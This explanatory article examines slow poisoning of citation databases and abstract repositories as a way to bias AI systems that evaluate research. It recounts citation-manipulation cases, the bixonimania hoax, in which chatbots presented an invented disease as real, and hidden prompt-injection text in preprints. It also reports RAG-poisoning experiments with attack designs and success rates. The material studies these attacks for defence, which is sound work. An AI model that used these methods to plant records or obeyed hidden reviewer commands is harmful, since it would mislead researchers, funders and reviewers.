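# Slow poisoning of citation databases and abstract repositories, and its effect on automated evaluation of research

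## What do automated evaluators of research read?

Slow poisoning of scholarly databases is a possible attack on AI systems that judge research. These systems often search a database of earlier work before scoring a paper or proposal, and outsiders can add to many of these databases. An attacker could add or alter a few harmless-looking entries at a time, over months or years, until searches returned a slanted picture of the field. The system might then favour one approach to a problem over an equally deserving rival. Nobody has confirmed such an attack on a scholarly database. Most of the relevant experiments tested quicker attacks on general-purpose search-and-answer systems, so the case for the slow version rests largely on inference.

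A literature index is a searchable database of scholarly records, each containing a work's title, authors, abstract, references and other metadata. A citation database is a literature index that tracks which works cite which, and often counts the citations. An abstract repository, such as a preprint server, stores titles, abstracts and sometimes full texts. An automated evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or filters papers, proposals or research ideas. Retrieval poisoning means adding or altering documents so that a system that retrieves them reaches the conclusion an attacker wants. Slow poisoning spreads these changes over months or years, in amounts too small to stand out.

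### Where the records come from

For anyone worried about planted records, the main difference between the large indexes is who decides what goes in.

| Index | What it holds | Who supplies the records | Check on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields, with full text | Authors | Moderators look at subject and scholarly form; no peer review |
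| PubMed | Biomedical abstracts, with links to full text | Publishers, and the full-text archive PubMed Central | Mostly a review of the journal, not of the single article; some manuscripts and preprints enter under funders' deposit rules |
| Crossref | Metadata for works with a DOI (a permanent identifier), often with reference lists | Member publishers and repositories | Crossref admits members and does not judge the works they register |
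| OpenAlex | Works, authors and citation links in all fields | Software that harvests Crossref, PubMed, arXiv, repositories and other sources | Automated |
| Semantic Scholar | Abstracts and citation links in all fields | Publishers, other indexes and a web crawler | Automated |
| Google Scholar | Articles, preprints, theses and books | A web crawler, with publishers' cooperation | Software that recognises the layout of a scholarly paper |

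PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, has the strictest entry requirements of the six, but for most of its content it vets the journal rather than each article. Someone at arXiv looks at each submission, but only to check that it fits the subject and resembles scholarship. Crossref is a registry and records what its members deposit.

The operators of OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar use software to collect most of their records from publishers, the web and one another's sources. Once one source accepts a doubtful preprint, copies will usually appear in the indexes that draw on it without anyone deciding to add them. Finding the same paper in four indexes is therefore weak evidence that four organisations checked it. People have exploited this before, mostly to inflate citation counts.

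### From record to verdict

An evaluator that consults an index usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches documents and then answers from them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the outside source to the delivered answer. For a literature index, the stages are roughly as follows.

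Software takes in each record and converts its text, typically title plus abstract, into a vector. This is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which an embedding model assigns in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. When a proposal arrives, the same model turns the proposal, or a search query written from it, into a vector as well. The retriever, the part of the system that scores documents against the question, then computes a similarity s(q, d) between the query vector q and each record vector d. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

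s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever sorts the records by this number and passes on the top k, which go into the model's prompt beside the proposal. The model writes its verdict from these records. Some systems search by keyword instead, or re-sort the first results with a second model, but they also keep only part of the list.

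None of these steps checks whether a record is true. The similarity score measures how close two texts are in subject and wording, and a record that scores below the cut-off can affect the verdict only through what the model learned in training. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which describes an assistant for judging how new a paper is, therefore calls the assistant's assessments conditional on the coverage of the collection searched.

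In one published system, a single retrieved item can halve a claim's novelty score. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ClaimNov, a novelty checker that extracts one to four claims from a proposal and, for each, retrieves at least ten of the nearest claims from a pool of earlier papers. A language model rates every match from 1 (unrelated) through 2 (same topic only) to 5 (the earlier paper fully covers the claim), and the program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then sorts them from strongest to weakest and takes a weighted average in which each weight is half the one before. The claim's novelty is 1 minus that average. If ten retrieved claims share only the topic, each scores 0.25 and the novelty score is 0.75. If one of the ten is replaced by a claim that fully covers the proposed one, novelty falls to about 0.37. The score does not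 decide the outcome alone, because a stronger model reads the matched claims and abstracts before passing or failing the proposal, but that model reads the same ten matches.

### Who consults an index, and who does not

Systems that generate research ideas depend most directly on an index. The best known is the AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* as a pipeline that runs from the idea to the written paper. The system drops ideas it judges not to be new before it runs any experiment. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reported that one of three papers the system produced passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

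Liu and colleagues examined how this filter and similar ones work. In the first version of the AI Scientist, a model searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and receives ten results each time, with title, abstract, venue, year and citation count. The software discards the idea if the model classifies it as already existing or reaches no decision in ten rounds. The second version queries the same index but sorts the results by citations, so citation counts as well as abstracts affect which results the model receives. In that version, the search only informs the write-up, and a human picks the idea to pursue.

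Other systems differ in what they search and how they use the results. AutoResearchClaw queries OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv together and compares keywords, but its result is only advisory. CoI-Agent reads up to five results for each of three queries and treats an empty search as proof of novelty, the opposite of the AI Scientist's default when a search is inconclusive. ResearchAgent does not search when it rates originality. Google's AI co-scientist does an initial screening from what the model learned in training, and searches the web or a collection the scientist supplies only for its fuller review.

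Stand-alone novelty checkers are more uniform, because all they do is compare new work with earlier work. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes a tool that collects the most relevant papers and has a model compare the idea with each. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, ran a larger system on more than 500 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and published the reports on their own website. For each submission, the system writes 6 to 12 queries to an academic search engine, keeps at most 50 papers on the overall task and 10 on each claimed contribution, and compares full texts. In their worked example, it reduced 2,328 raw results to 73 papers. They chose to rank papers by relevance and ignore citation counts and venue prestige. An attacker would presumably gain nothing there by inflating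 citations, but might still gain from an abstract written to rank as relevant.

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes a different approach, which measures an idea's novelty by how densely other papers surround it in embedding databases of more than 30 million publications. The number of nearby papers therefore affects the result, regardless of what those papers found.

Literature-synthesis tools answer a researcher's question with a cited summary. OpenScholar, for instance, draws on about 45 million open-access papers. These tools do not issue verdicts on research, so they evaluate it only indirectly, when a referee or funder relies on their summaries.

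AI reviewers, which write reports on finished papers, often consult only the paper itself. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates fifteen systems for in-depth review and lists a literature corpus among the external tools of six. That count may be too high, because Liu and colleagues class one of the six, CycleResearcher, as judging from its trained parameters alone.

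### What conferences officially use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, sort uses of AI in peer review by how much authority the AI has. From least to most, these are giving feedback to authors, helping human reviewers, writing an official review, and scoring papers or recommending acceptance. At ICLR 2025, for example, an AI system helped reviewers by sending optional suggestions on 18,946 review reports, and reviewers revised 5,031 of them. They also cite an estimate that AI tools had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9% of the review text at four conferences after ChatGPT appeared. That use was mostly private, and there is no way to tell what, if anything, those tools looked up.

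In January 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. ICML reports that reviewers never saw this feedback.

The largest official deployment is the review pilot at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI report, alongside at least two human ones, in the first of two phases. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assess each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The reports contained no scores or recommendations,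 and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) left all decisions to humans, although the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced could read the AI reports.

Only the significance stage looked outside the paper, and it used a general web search tool rather than a literature index. The prompt instructed the model to use only work published at top venues and disregard preprints. This would exclude a fake preprint only if the model complied, and the model would still have to work out from a web page whether a work had been peer reviewed. The stage also handled the part of reviewing that participants trusted least. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI reports judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the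 paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

AAAI continued the pilot in revised form for AAAI-27, which held its reviewing in the second half of 2026. In its call for papers, AAAI again barred the AI from giving ratings or recommendations, and let reviewers see the AI report only after they had submitted their own reviews.

Official venues have so far kept automated evaluators out of decisions on papers, and the largest did not connect theirs to an index. Research-generating systems can both search an index and discard ideas, and an idea they wrongly discard never gets tested. If slow poisoning has a target today, it is more likely to be these systems than conference reviewing.

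### Three different attacks

Retrieval poisoning is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning. *When AI reviews science* distinguishes two sources of information that an AI referee relies on: the data that trained the model, and the outside knowledge it retrieves when it judges. Poisoning the training data changes the model. It has no effect until a developer trains on the tainted text, and afterwards it persists even if someone deletes the source. Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the model. It can work as soon as the index takes in the record, and it stops when the record disappears or drops below the retrieval cut-off. One preprint could poison both sources, since developers train on papers that indexes also hold. According to the same review article, there was no known confirmed attack on academic paper datasets as of early 2026.

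Prompt injection uses instructions in place of evidence. An author hides a command in a submitted manuscript, in white or microscopic type, telling any AI reviewer to be favourable. An audit in July 2025 found such text in 18 arXiv preprints. The command affects only reviews of that paper, and anyone who extracts the text can read it. A command can also sit in a document that the system retrieves, which Xu and colleagues treat as a separate point of attack from poisoned content. However, a record containing a hidden command would fail inspection, whereas slow poisoning depends on records that pass. AAAI's examples of punishable conduct include prompt injection against its review system, but none mentions seeding the outside literature that such a system might search.

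### A worked case

An imaginary index holds 2,000 abstracts on one subject. Half support research line A and half support research line B. A research line is a group of studies that pursue one approach and compete with other lines for attention and money. A and B might be studies of two rival materials for the same battery. About 40 new abstracts arrive each month, or 480 a year, so the index would double in a little over four years. An automated evaluator retrieves the top 10 abstracts before it scores a proposal.

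Those ten are half of one per cent of the index. If the retriever drew them at random, five would come from each line on average, and a split of seven to three or worse would occur about one time in three. Real retrieval is not random, because a proposal in line A shares vocabulary with A's abstracts and will retrieve more of them. A question about the battery in general should retrieve a mixture. A larger share of the ten does not always help a line. A novelty check that finds ten close A abstracts will count them against a new A proposal, but an evaluator judging how promising A is will count ten A abstracts with good results in A's favour.

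## Who can change a scholarly index, and has it been done?

Anyone who wants to bias the ten abstracts that the evaluator reads in the battery example must add records to the index, change existing records, or tamper with the search that picks ten out of 2,000. People have added and changed records many times, mostly to raise citation counts. One team did so to test whether chatbots would treat an invented disease as real.

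### What each party can alter

An author who posts a preprint writes the title, abstract, full text and reference list of a new record. The title and abstract determine which queries retrieve that record. A citation database adds one to the citation count of every work on the reference list, so an author can raise the count of a friend's paper without access to that paper's record.

Publishers have more reach because other indexes copy the metadata they deposit with Crossref, and publishers can revise a deposit later. Readers of the article do not see the deposit, so they will not notice if the two differ.

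Users can do less. A researcher with a Google Scholar profile can edit the details of the papers on it, merge duplicates, add missing papers and remove wrong ones. Some indexes also accept error reports from anyone. None of the cases below depended on such edits or reports.

The staff of an index can change anything in it, including the rule that ranks the results. The companies that supply its crawler, embedding model or search interface can change much of what an evaluator receives, and so could an intruder in those companies' systems.

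*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades attackers on seven levels, based on powers like these. The paper is about deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the open web over many rounds and write reports with citations. The table below adapts the seven levels to literature indexes.

| Level | On the open web | In a literature index |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No attacker; a model invents references | Accidental contamination: false material that enters without any plan to bias evaluation |
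| C1 | Publish one's own pages | Post a preprint, register a new article, or put a paper where a crawler will find it |
| C2 | Edit other people's pages that agents often retrieve | Change an existing record, or the citation count attached to it |
| C3 | Insert entries into the list of search results | The same, through a malicious or compromised tool between evaluator and index |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | Submit a proposal whose wording steers the evaluator's search |
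| C5 | Watch the agent's queries | Learn which phrases an evaluator searches for |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service or crawler | Control the index, its search service or its embedding model |

The levels do not transfer perfectly from the web to citation databases. A new web page leaves other people's pages unchanged, but a new paper in a citation database raises the citation count of every work it cites, so an attacker who can only publish (C1) already has some power over existing records (C2). The last row also covers more than the original, because Luo and colleagues exclude attacks on the search index itself.

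One review searched the literature from January 2023 to September 2026 and coded 34 studies. The studies most often assumed an attacker who publishes pages of their own. None tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product, and none covered an attacker who controls a supplier. That attacker is the most powerful, because one altered ranking rule would reach every evaluator that queries the index, while a planted preprint reaches only those whose queries retrieve it.

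Editing an old record has an advantage over planting a new one. Luo and colleagues point out that a web page which agents already retrieve is often already ranked, so someone who edits it does not have to compete for a position. The same should hold for a well-cited paper in any index that sorts results by citations.

They also argue that a realistic attacker knows neither the user's queries nor the agent's model and prompts. This is less true of automated evaluators, because some, like the AI Scientist, are open source, and anyone can read how they phrase their searches.

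### False papers in Google Scholar

Google Scholar has attracted most of the experiments because it is so easy to get papers past its crawler. In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented a researcher, Ike Antkare ("I can't care"), and posted meaningless computer-generated papers that all cited the same set of works. Antkare became one of the world's leading scientists by Google Scholar's figures. That year Beel and Gipp also tried to push papers up the search results with computer-generated articles, duplicates, and altered copies of published papers with new references. They also hid citations in white text on a white background.

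In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) set out to show that anyone could manipulate Google Scholar's citation counts without special software. At the end of January 2012 they posted a trial paper that cited 36 works by Torres-Salinas. Google Scholar emailed him about the new citations on 18 February. They then invented an author, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador, and wrote six documents in that name, largely by running text from their research group's website through Google Translate. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for a total of 774 citations. In their working paper of May 2012, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, they put the work at less than half a day.

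They placed the files on a University of Granada web page on 17 April, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May. The table gives the three authors' figures before and after. The later figures include a few genuine citations from the same weeks. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. The i10-index is the number of papers with at least ten citations.

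| Researcher | Citations | h-index | i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |

The citations also raised the counts of co-authors and 51 journals. One journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th in Google's ranking of Spanish-language journals if Google had updated it then.

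Removing the records took longer than adding them. The three researchers deleted their files on 17 May, but the records and citations were still there on 29 May, when they published the working paper. Two days later Google erased Pantani-Contador and hid the three researchers' profiles for some weeks. The trial paper from January, which the working paper had not mentioned, stayed until weeks after the profiles came back. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues concluded that Google had reacted to their announcement and had not detected the deception on its own.

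### References that exist only in the metadata

In May 2022 Labbé and three other researchers drew attention to a journal article with 107 citations and 62 downloads. It had been online for less than two months, and Google Scholar listed no citations to it. Most of the supposed citations came from three journals of an Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy, but the researchers opened the citing articles and did not find the reference in them. The publisher had included the reference in the metadata it registered with Crossref for those articles.

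Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, measured the practice in those three journals by comparing the number of references on each article's web page with the number at Crossref. Of 3,506 articles, 230 had a longer list at Crossref. The extra references totalled 5,978, or 9.1% of the 65,836 that the publisher had registered for the three journals.

They call this figure a lower bound, because comparing lengths misses false references that replaced true ones. The figure also includes some careless errors. For one article, the publisher had registered the same 27 references four times. But carelessness does not explain why one scholar gained 3,103 extra citations and another 1,564.

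One article lists seven references, but Crossref held those seven and 40 irrelevant ones. Dimensions, a citation database that draws on Crossref, listed thirteen of the irrelevant ones and none of the seven real ones. Across the three journals, Dimensions contained at least 1,016 surplus references and lacked at least 40.7% of the genuine ones.

Of the documented cases, this one should worry developers of automated evaluators most, because nobody could have found the fraud by inspecting the articles. Software that sorts search results by citations, as the second version of the AI Scientist does, would rank the inflated works higher if its index had copied the deposit. Nobody has tested how much that would change an evaluator's verdict.

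### Citations for sale

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, repeated the Google Scholar experiment with newer tools and then bought citations. They had ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news under the name of a fictional author at a fictional university. The articles cited only one another, so that no real scientist would benefit.

The team tried four servers. They could not open an account on arXiv, which required an email address from a credible institution or an endorsement from an existing user. The other three accepted the articles, one of them instantly. Google Scholar then credited the non-existent author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, making them the 36th most cited researcher under the label "Fake News". It also created records for papers that existed only as entries in the reference lists.

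One server deleted the account and the articles two weeks after publication, but the articles' citations stayed in Google Scholar. An attacker could therefore delete the articles without losing the citations, and some may have done so. Of the articles that cited five real authors with very irregular profiles, 32% were no longer on the servers that had hosted them, although Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether the authors or the servers had removed them.

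The team traced one of those five authors to a website that advertised a service for boosting citations. They contacted it in the fictional author's name and bought 50 citations, which appeared within weeks in five papers. Four of the five were published one after another in the same special issue of a chemistry journal, though they dealt with the politics of fake news. Two of the five cited none of their listed references in the text. Several other people had received blocks of identical citations from the same papers, so the seller probably filled orders in batches.

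As of early 2024, little had changed since Labbé's test. Google had removed some false records after their creators disclosed them, but its crawler still took in fabricated papers and kept their citations after the papers were gone. The barriers that worked were at the repositories, in arXiv's rule on accounts and one server's late moderation. In October 2023, Besançon and colleagues were still asking for somebody to compare the records deposited at Crossref with the articles themselves.

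### Bixonimania

These schemes all changed numbers, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, changed what AI systems told people about a disease. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she wanted a clear example to show students how web material ends up in a language model's answers. She invented bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids supposedly caused by too much blue light. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and posted two reports on the server Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May.

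The team filled the reports with clues for human readers. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial on fifty "made-up individuals". The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the title ends with "r-BS design". The listed funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The trial sorts participants by Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI, and its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Three of the nine references have the word bixonimania in their titles, but the team had only just coined the word, so those papers cannot exist.

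Chatbots still presented bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described it as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers followed a direct question about bixonimania, and others a question about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies and asked about screens, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the rest.

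The chatbots presumably found the texts by searching the web, which would make this a case of retrieval poisoning, although she presented the experiment as a lesson about training data. The first preprint appeared in the last days of April and the second in May, so the chatbots' April answers could have drawn only on the blog posts and perhaps the first preprint. A company could not have trained and released a new model on those texts so soon.

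Bixonimania entered the peer-reviewed literature in November 2024, when the medical journal Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 hospital patients in India with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion presents the disease as "an emerging form" of the condition, with research on the mechanism under way. The three authors, the reviewers and the editors all failed to catch it. Osmanovic Thunström said that this mention made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she gave no before-and-after figures.

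Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, just after the press reported the hoax, and said it did so because the preprint's content was fabricated. The preprint had been online for 23 months.

The experiment shows that a joke could pass every filter between a preprint server and either a chatbot or a journal. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator can be biased. The team invented the word "bixonimania", so a search for it could return only what they had written. A planted abstract in the battery index would have to outrank some of 2,000 others, and the model would read it alongside nine more. The team also did not report how often each chatbot gave the false answer, so there is no attack success rate (the share of test runs that end in the conclusion the attacker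 wanted).

The citation in Cureus may matter more for slow poisoning than the chatbots' replies do. Banchhor and colleagues had no part in the hoax, and their data on 250 patients were unrelated to it. Their citation put the preprint's claim into an otherwise ordinary article, where a check for fake authors or invented universities would not have found it.

### Who would want to, and who would need years

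The real manipulation described above, unlike the experiments, seems mostly to serve careers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed staff at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most respondents said they considered citation counts when hiring or promoting, and over 60% of these took the counts from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the shares are rough, but the incentive is clear. Someone who buys citations wants a higher count before the next hiring round and has no stake in which line of research wins. Such a buyer benefits from a fast increase, and the suspicious authors in the study had gained citations in sudden jumps, at least tenfold in a single year. But the team had searched for jumps of that size, so its sample would have missed anyone who bought citations gradually.

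Commercial motives are more varied. The citation seller earns a fee. Luo and colleagues count promotion as a separate goal for attackers on research agents, since anyone with something to sell gains when an AI system ranks it first. They cite Nestaas and colleagues, who describe AI search as a prisoner's dilemma in which every content owner has a reason to manipulate the results, whatever the others do. A firm with a product to launch would want results within weeks. A firm whose patents depend on battery material A could wait longer, since it would gain if evaluators marked down proposals on material B year after year. Companies have paid before to cast doubt on inconvenient research.

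None of the documented cases had a political motive. A government or movement might have the patience for a slow attack if it wanted to discredit a field, but it would not need one to sway a single vote. Political actors do have an opportunity, however. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which AI answers to political questions in Japan and the United States often relied on sources where outsiders can easily place content.

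A personal rival needs the least time. A single record that seems to cover the same claim may be enough to make a proposal fail a novelty check, provided it enters the index first.

Slow poisoning makes sense only for someone who wants to change the direction of a field and must stay unnoticed through several rounds of funding decisions. Suppose such a person wanted to add a hundred abstracts favouring line A to the battery index, which usually takes in 40 a month. Adding them all in one month would more than triple the intake, and someone would probably ask why. Spread over four years, they would come to about two a month. This requires a long wait and a good deal of work, with no certainty of success, which rules out most people who buy citations.

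### No confirmed attack on an evaluator

Wang and colleagues judge that contaminating the paper collections AI reviewers learn from or consult would be hard to notice and only moderately difficult to carry out. They base this partly on successful attacks in other domains. They knew of no confirmed case of such contamination when their article was accepted in February 2026.

Bixonimania became widely known two months later and is the nearest thing to a counterexample. Osmanovic Thunström's team placed false records in an abstract repository, and AI systems repeated them. But the systems were chatbots giving health advice, and the team meant the fraud as a demonstration and made it as obvious as it could. The survey by Luo and colleagues runs to September 2026 and adds no real attack on a scholarly index, though it covers published experiments and may have missed an incident.

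The known frauds were discovered because they were crude. Labbé and colleagues noticed an article with more citations than downloads, and Ibrahim and colleagues found authors whose citations had multiplied within a year. Neither group would have found anything if someone had added true or plausible abstracts a few at a time.

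## How does a planted record change what a system concludes?

A record planted in the battery index has no effect until two things have happened. The retriever must pass it to the language model, and the model must adopt its claim. If the model never reaches the attacker's conclusion without seeing the record, the attack success rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

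If a planted record turns up in nine searches out of ten, and the model's answer follows it in half of those, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Researchers have measured both rates, though mostly on systems that answer general-knowledge questions.

### Getting into the top ten

Rank the honest records by their similarity to a question q, and call the k-th best of them h_k. A single planted record p enters the top k if

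s(q, p) > s(q, h_k)

Each additional planted record is harder to get into the top k, because it must displace a higher-ranked honest record. The j-th best planted record has to outscore the honest record ranked k − j + 1. In the battery index, where k is 10, the best planted abstract must outscore the tenth-best honest one, and the fifth-best planted abstract must outscore the sixth-best honest one. To fill all ten places, an attacker would need ten abstracts that each outscore the best honest one.

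This condition does not depend on the size of the index. Suppose an evaluator asks about the battery in general, and the ten best honest abstracts include five for each line. The table shows what happens when someone adds abstracts that favour line A.

| Abstracts added for line A | Line A's share of the index | Line A's share of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| 5, all scoring above the sixth-best honest abstract | 50.1% | 7 or 8 of 10 |
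| 500, all scoring below the tenth-best honest abstract | 60% | 5 of 10 |

When a system evaluates a claim about a battery, five planted abstracts about that claim affect its conclusion more than 500 about other aspects of the battery. Someone who monitored only the overall balance of the index would worry about the larger but less effective attack.

If a system retrieves the ten best matches for a question, a planted abstract must score higher than the tenth-best honest paper to be included. This is easier in a new field, where that paper may be only loosely related to the question, than in a crowded field, where it is still a very good match. By this reasoning, new lines of research are the most vulnerable.

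Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how much AI-written documents' share of search results can differ from their share of the pool being searched. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web documents from Google's results, then added AI-written documents one at a time until there were twenty. They tested two kinds. For the search-optimised kind, a model merged genuine search results into a new article and added keywords that make a page easy to find. For the false kind, a model wrote an article without those sources, then replaced names and figures with wrong ones. The two rankers that chose the top ten were a language model and BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

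| AI-written share of the pool | Search-optimised text in the top 10 (BM25 / language model) | False text in the top 10 (BM25 / language model) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 14% / under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 24% / under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 19% / under 0.1% |

Text that made up two-thirds of the pool could thus make up four-fifths of the results or almost none of them, depending on the kind of text and the ranker. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% as search-optimised text took over, so a drop in quality would not have alerted anybody. Even when false text made up a fifth of BM25's results, the answering model hardly ever cited it, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%. The pools held at most thirty documents per question, so the percentages will not carry over to a large index. But they suggest that competent, mostly accurate text is much more likely to reach the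 final answers than careless falsehood.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the founding experiment on whether planted texts are retrieved and whether they change a model's answer. It used three standard question-answering collections: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (about 5.2 million), which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (about 8.8 million), which draws on web pages. The team picked 100 questions from each collection. For each question, they chose a false answer and planted five texts that supported it. Each text combined a part that resembled the question, so that the retriever would select it, with a part that asserted the false answer, so that the model would repeat it.

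With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The attacker had no access to the retriever in these runs. Access to the retriever's internal parameters improved the results only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Success rates were 94 to 100% on a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

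For comparison, Zou and colleagues planted texts that met only one of the two conditions. Texts that just repeated the question reached the model every time, but the system gave the false answer in only 3% of cases. Texts optimised to sway the model but not to match the question never reached it, and the system gave the false answer in 2% of cases. Both percentages are for the Natural Questions dataset.

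The high success rates should be read with care because the retriever passed on five texts and the attackers had planted five, so the model usually read only planted material. When the team let the retriever pass on fifty texts, of which at most five were planted, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high for a tenth of the evidence.

The team also tested the attack on a fact-checking task, in which the system decides whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or leave it open. This task is closer to judging a proposal than naming a chief executive is, and the attack succeeded for 97 of 100 claims. When the team asked 1,000 questions it had not targeted, the system retrieved planted texts for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker who wanted to bias evaluations across a whole field would therefore need records that match many different proposals,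 or records general enough to match most of them.

### When honest papers compete

Most of the questions in Natural Questions have only one correct text in the top five, so the planted texts had few correct ones to compete with. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen attacks on five collections, then enlarged each collection twice with more texts that gave the correct answer.

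The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded in 62% of cases on the original Natural Questions collection. The team attributed the drop from the earlier 97% to a different answering model, GPT-4o-mini. Success fell to 11% after the medium enlargement of the collection and 3% after the large one. Most of this decline occurred during retrieval, where the planted texts' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 48% and then 19%. Across all five collections, success after the large enlargement was between 3% and 11%.

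This is the best evidence that a mature literature resists poisoning without active defense. A literature index often holds dozens of papers on a question, and an attacker's texts have to outscore them. But resistance varied with the attack. CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, still succeeded in 12 to 44% of cases after the large enlargement. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute this to its design, which maximizes the effect of each planted text.

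### One document per question

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops that approach further, with an attacker who may plant a single document for each question. The document concedes that the accepted answer used to be right, invents events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new answer. Scientists do revise their conclusions, so an abstract like this would not look odd in a literature index.

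With four small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the attack succeeded in 86 to 91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74 to 80% on HotpotQA and 61 to 63% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, succeeded in 22 to 46%.

However, the collections were far smaller than those in the PoisonedRAG experiments. For Natural Questions, the index contained 115 to 127 honest passages, and the team added 100 planted ones. Planted passages therefore made up nearly half of the index, and they also made up nearly half of the average top five. HotpotQA had 200 honest passages. Only the MS-MARCO test, with 9,139 honest passages, resembled a small literature index. In that test, planted passages made up about 1% of the index and 14% of the average top five.

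On MS-MARCO, at least one planted document reached the model for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded for 61 to 63%. If the attack could succeed only when the model received a planted document, the models adopted the false claim in roughly 90% or more of those cases. Attacks could also succeed without a high rank. On Natural Questions, a planted document came first in only 47% of ToxicRAG's searches, against 90% of PoisonedRAG's, yet ToxicRAG succeeded at least about twice as often. A persuasive abstract ranked fifth may therefore do more harm than a clumsy one that ranks higher.

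Lu, Li and colleagues list the small size of their collections as a limitation. In a separate test, they added random background documents until the HotpotQA collection held 100,000, and their attack's success varied less than a rival attack's. But random documents are less likely than other papers on the same subject to displace a planted record from the top five results.

### Which design choices matter

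In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared all 432 combinations of two collections, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, four ways of splitting documents into chunks, and two answering models. They used a regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

The answering model had the largest effect on whether the poisoning succeeded. The success rate was 17 percentage points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Compared with BM25, a retriever that follows links between documents lowered the rate by 14 points, and one that compares embedding vectors lowered it by 7. Chunk size, which engineers often adjust, made hardly any difference.

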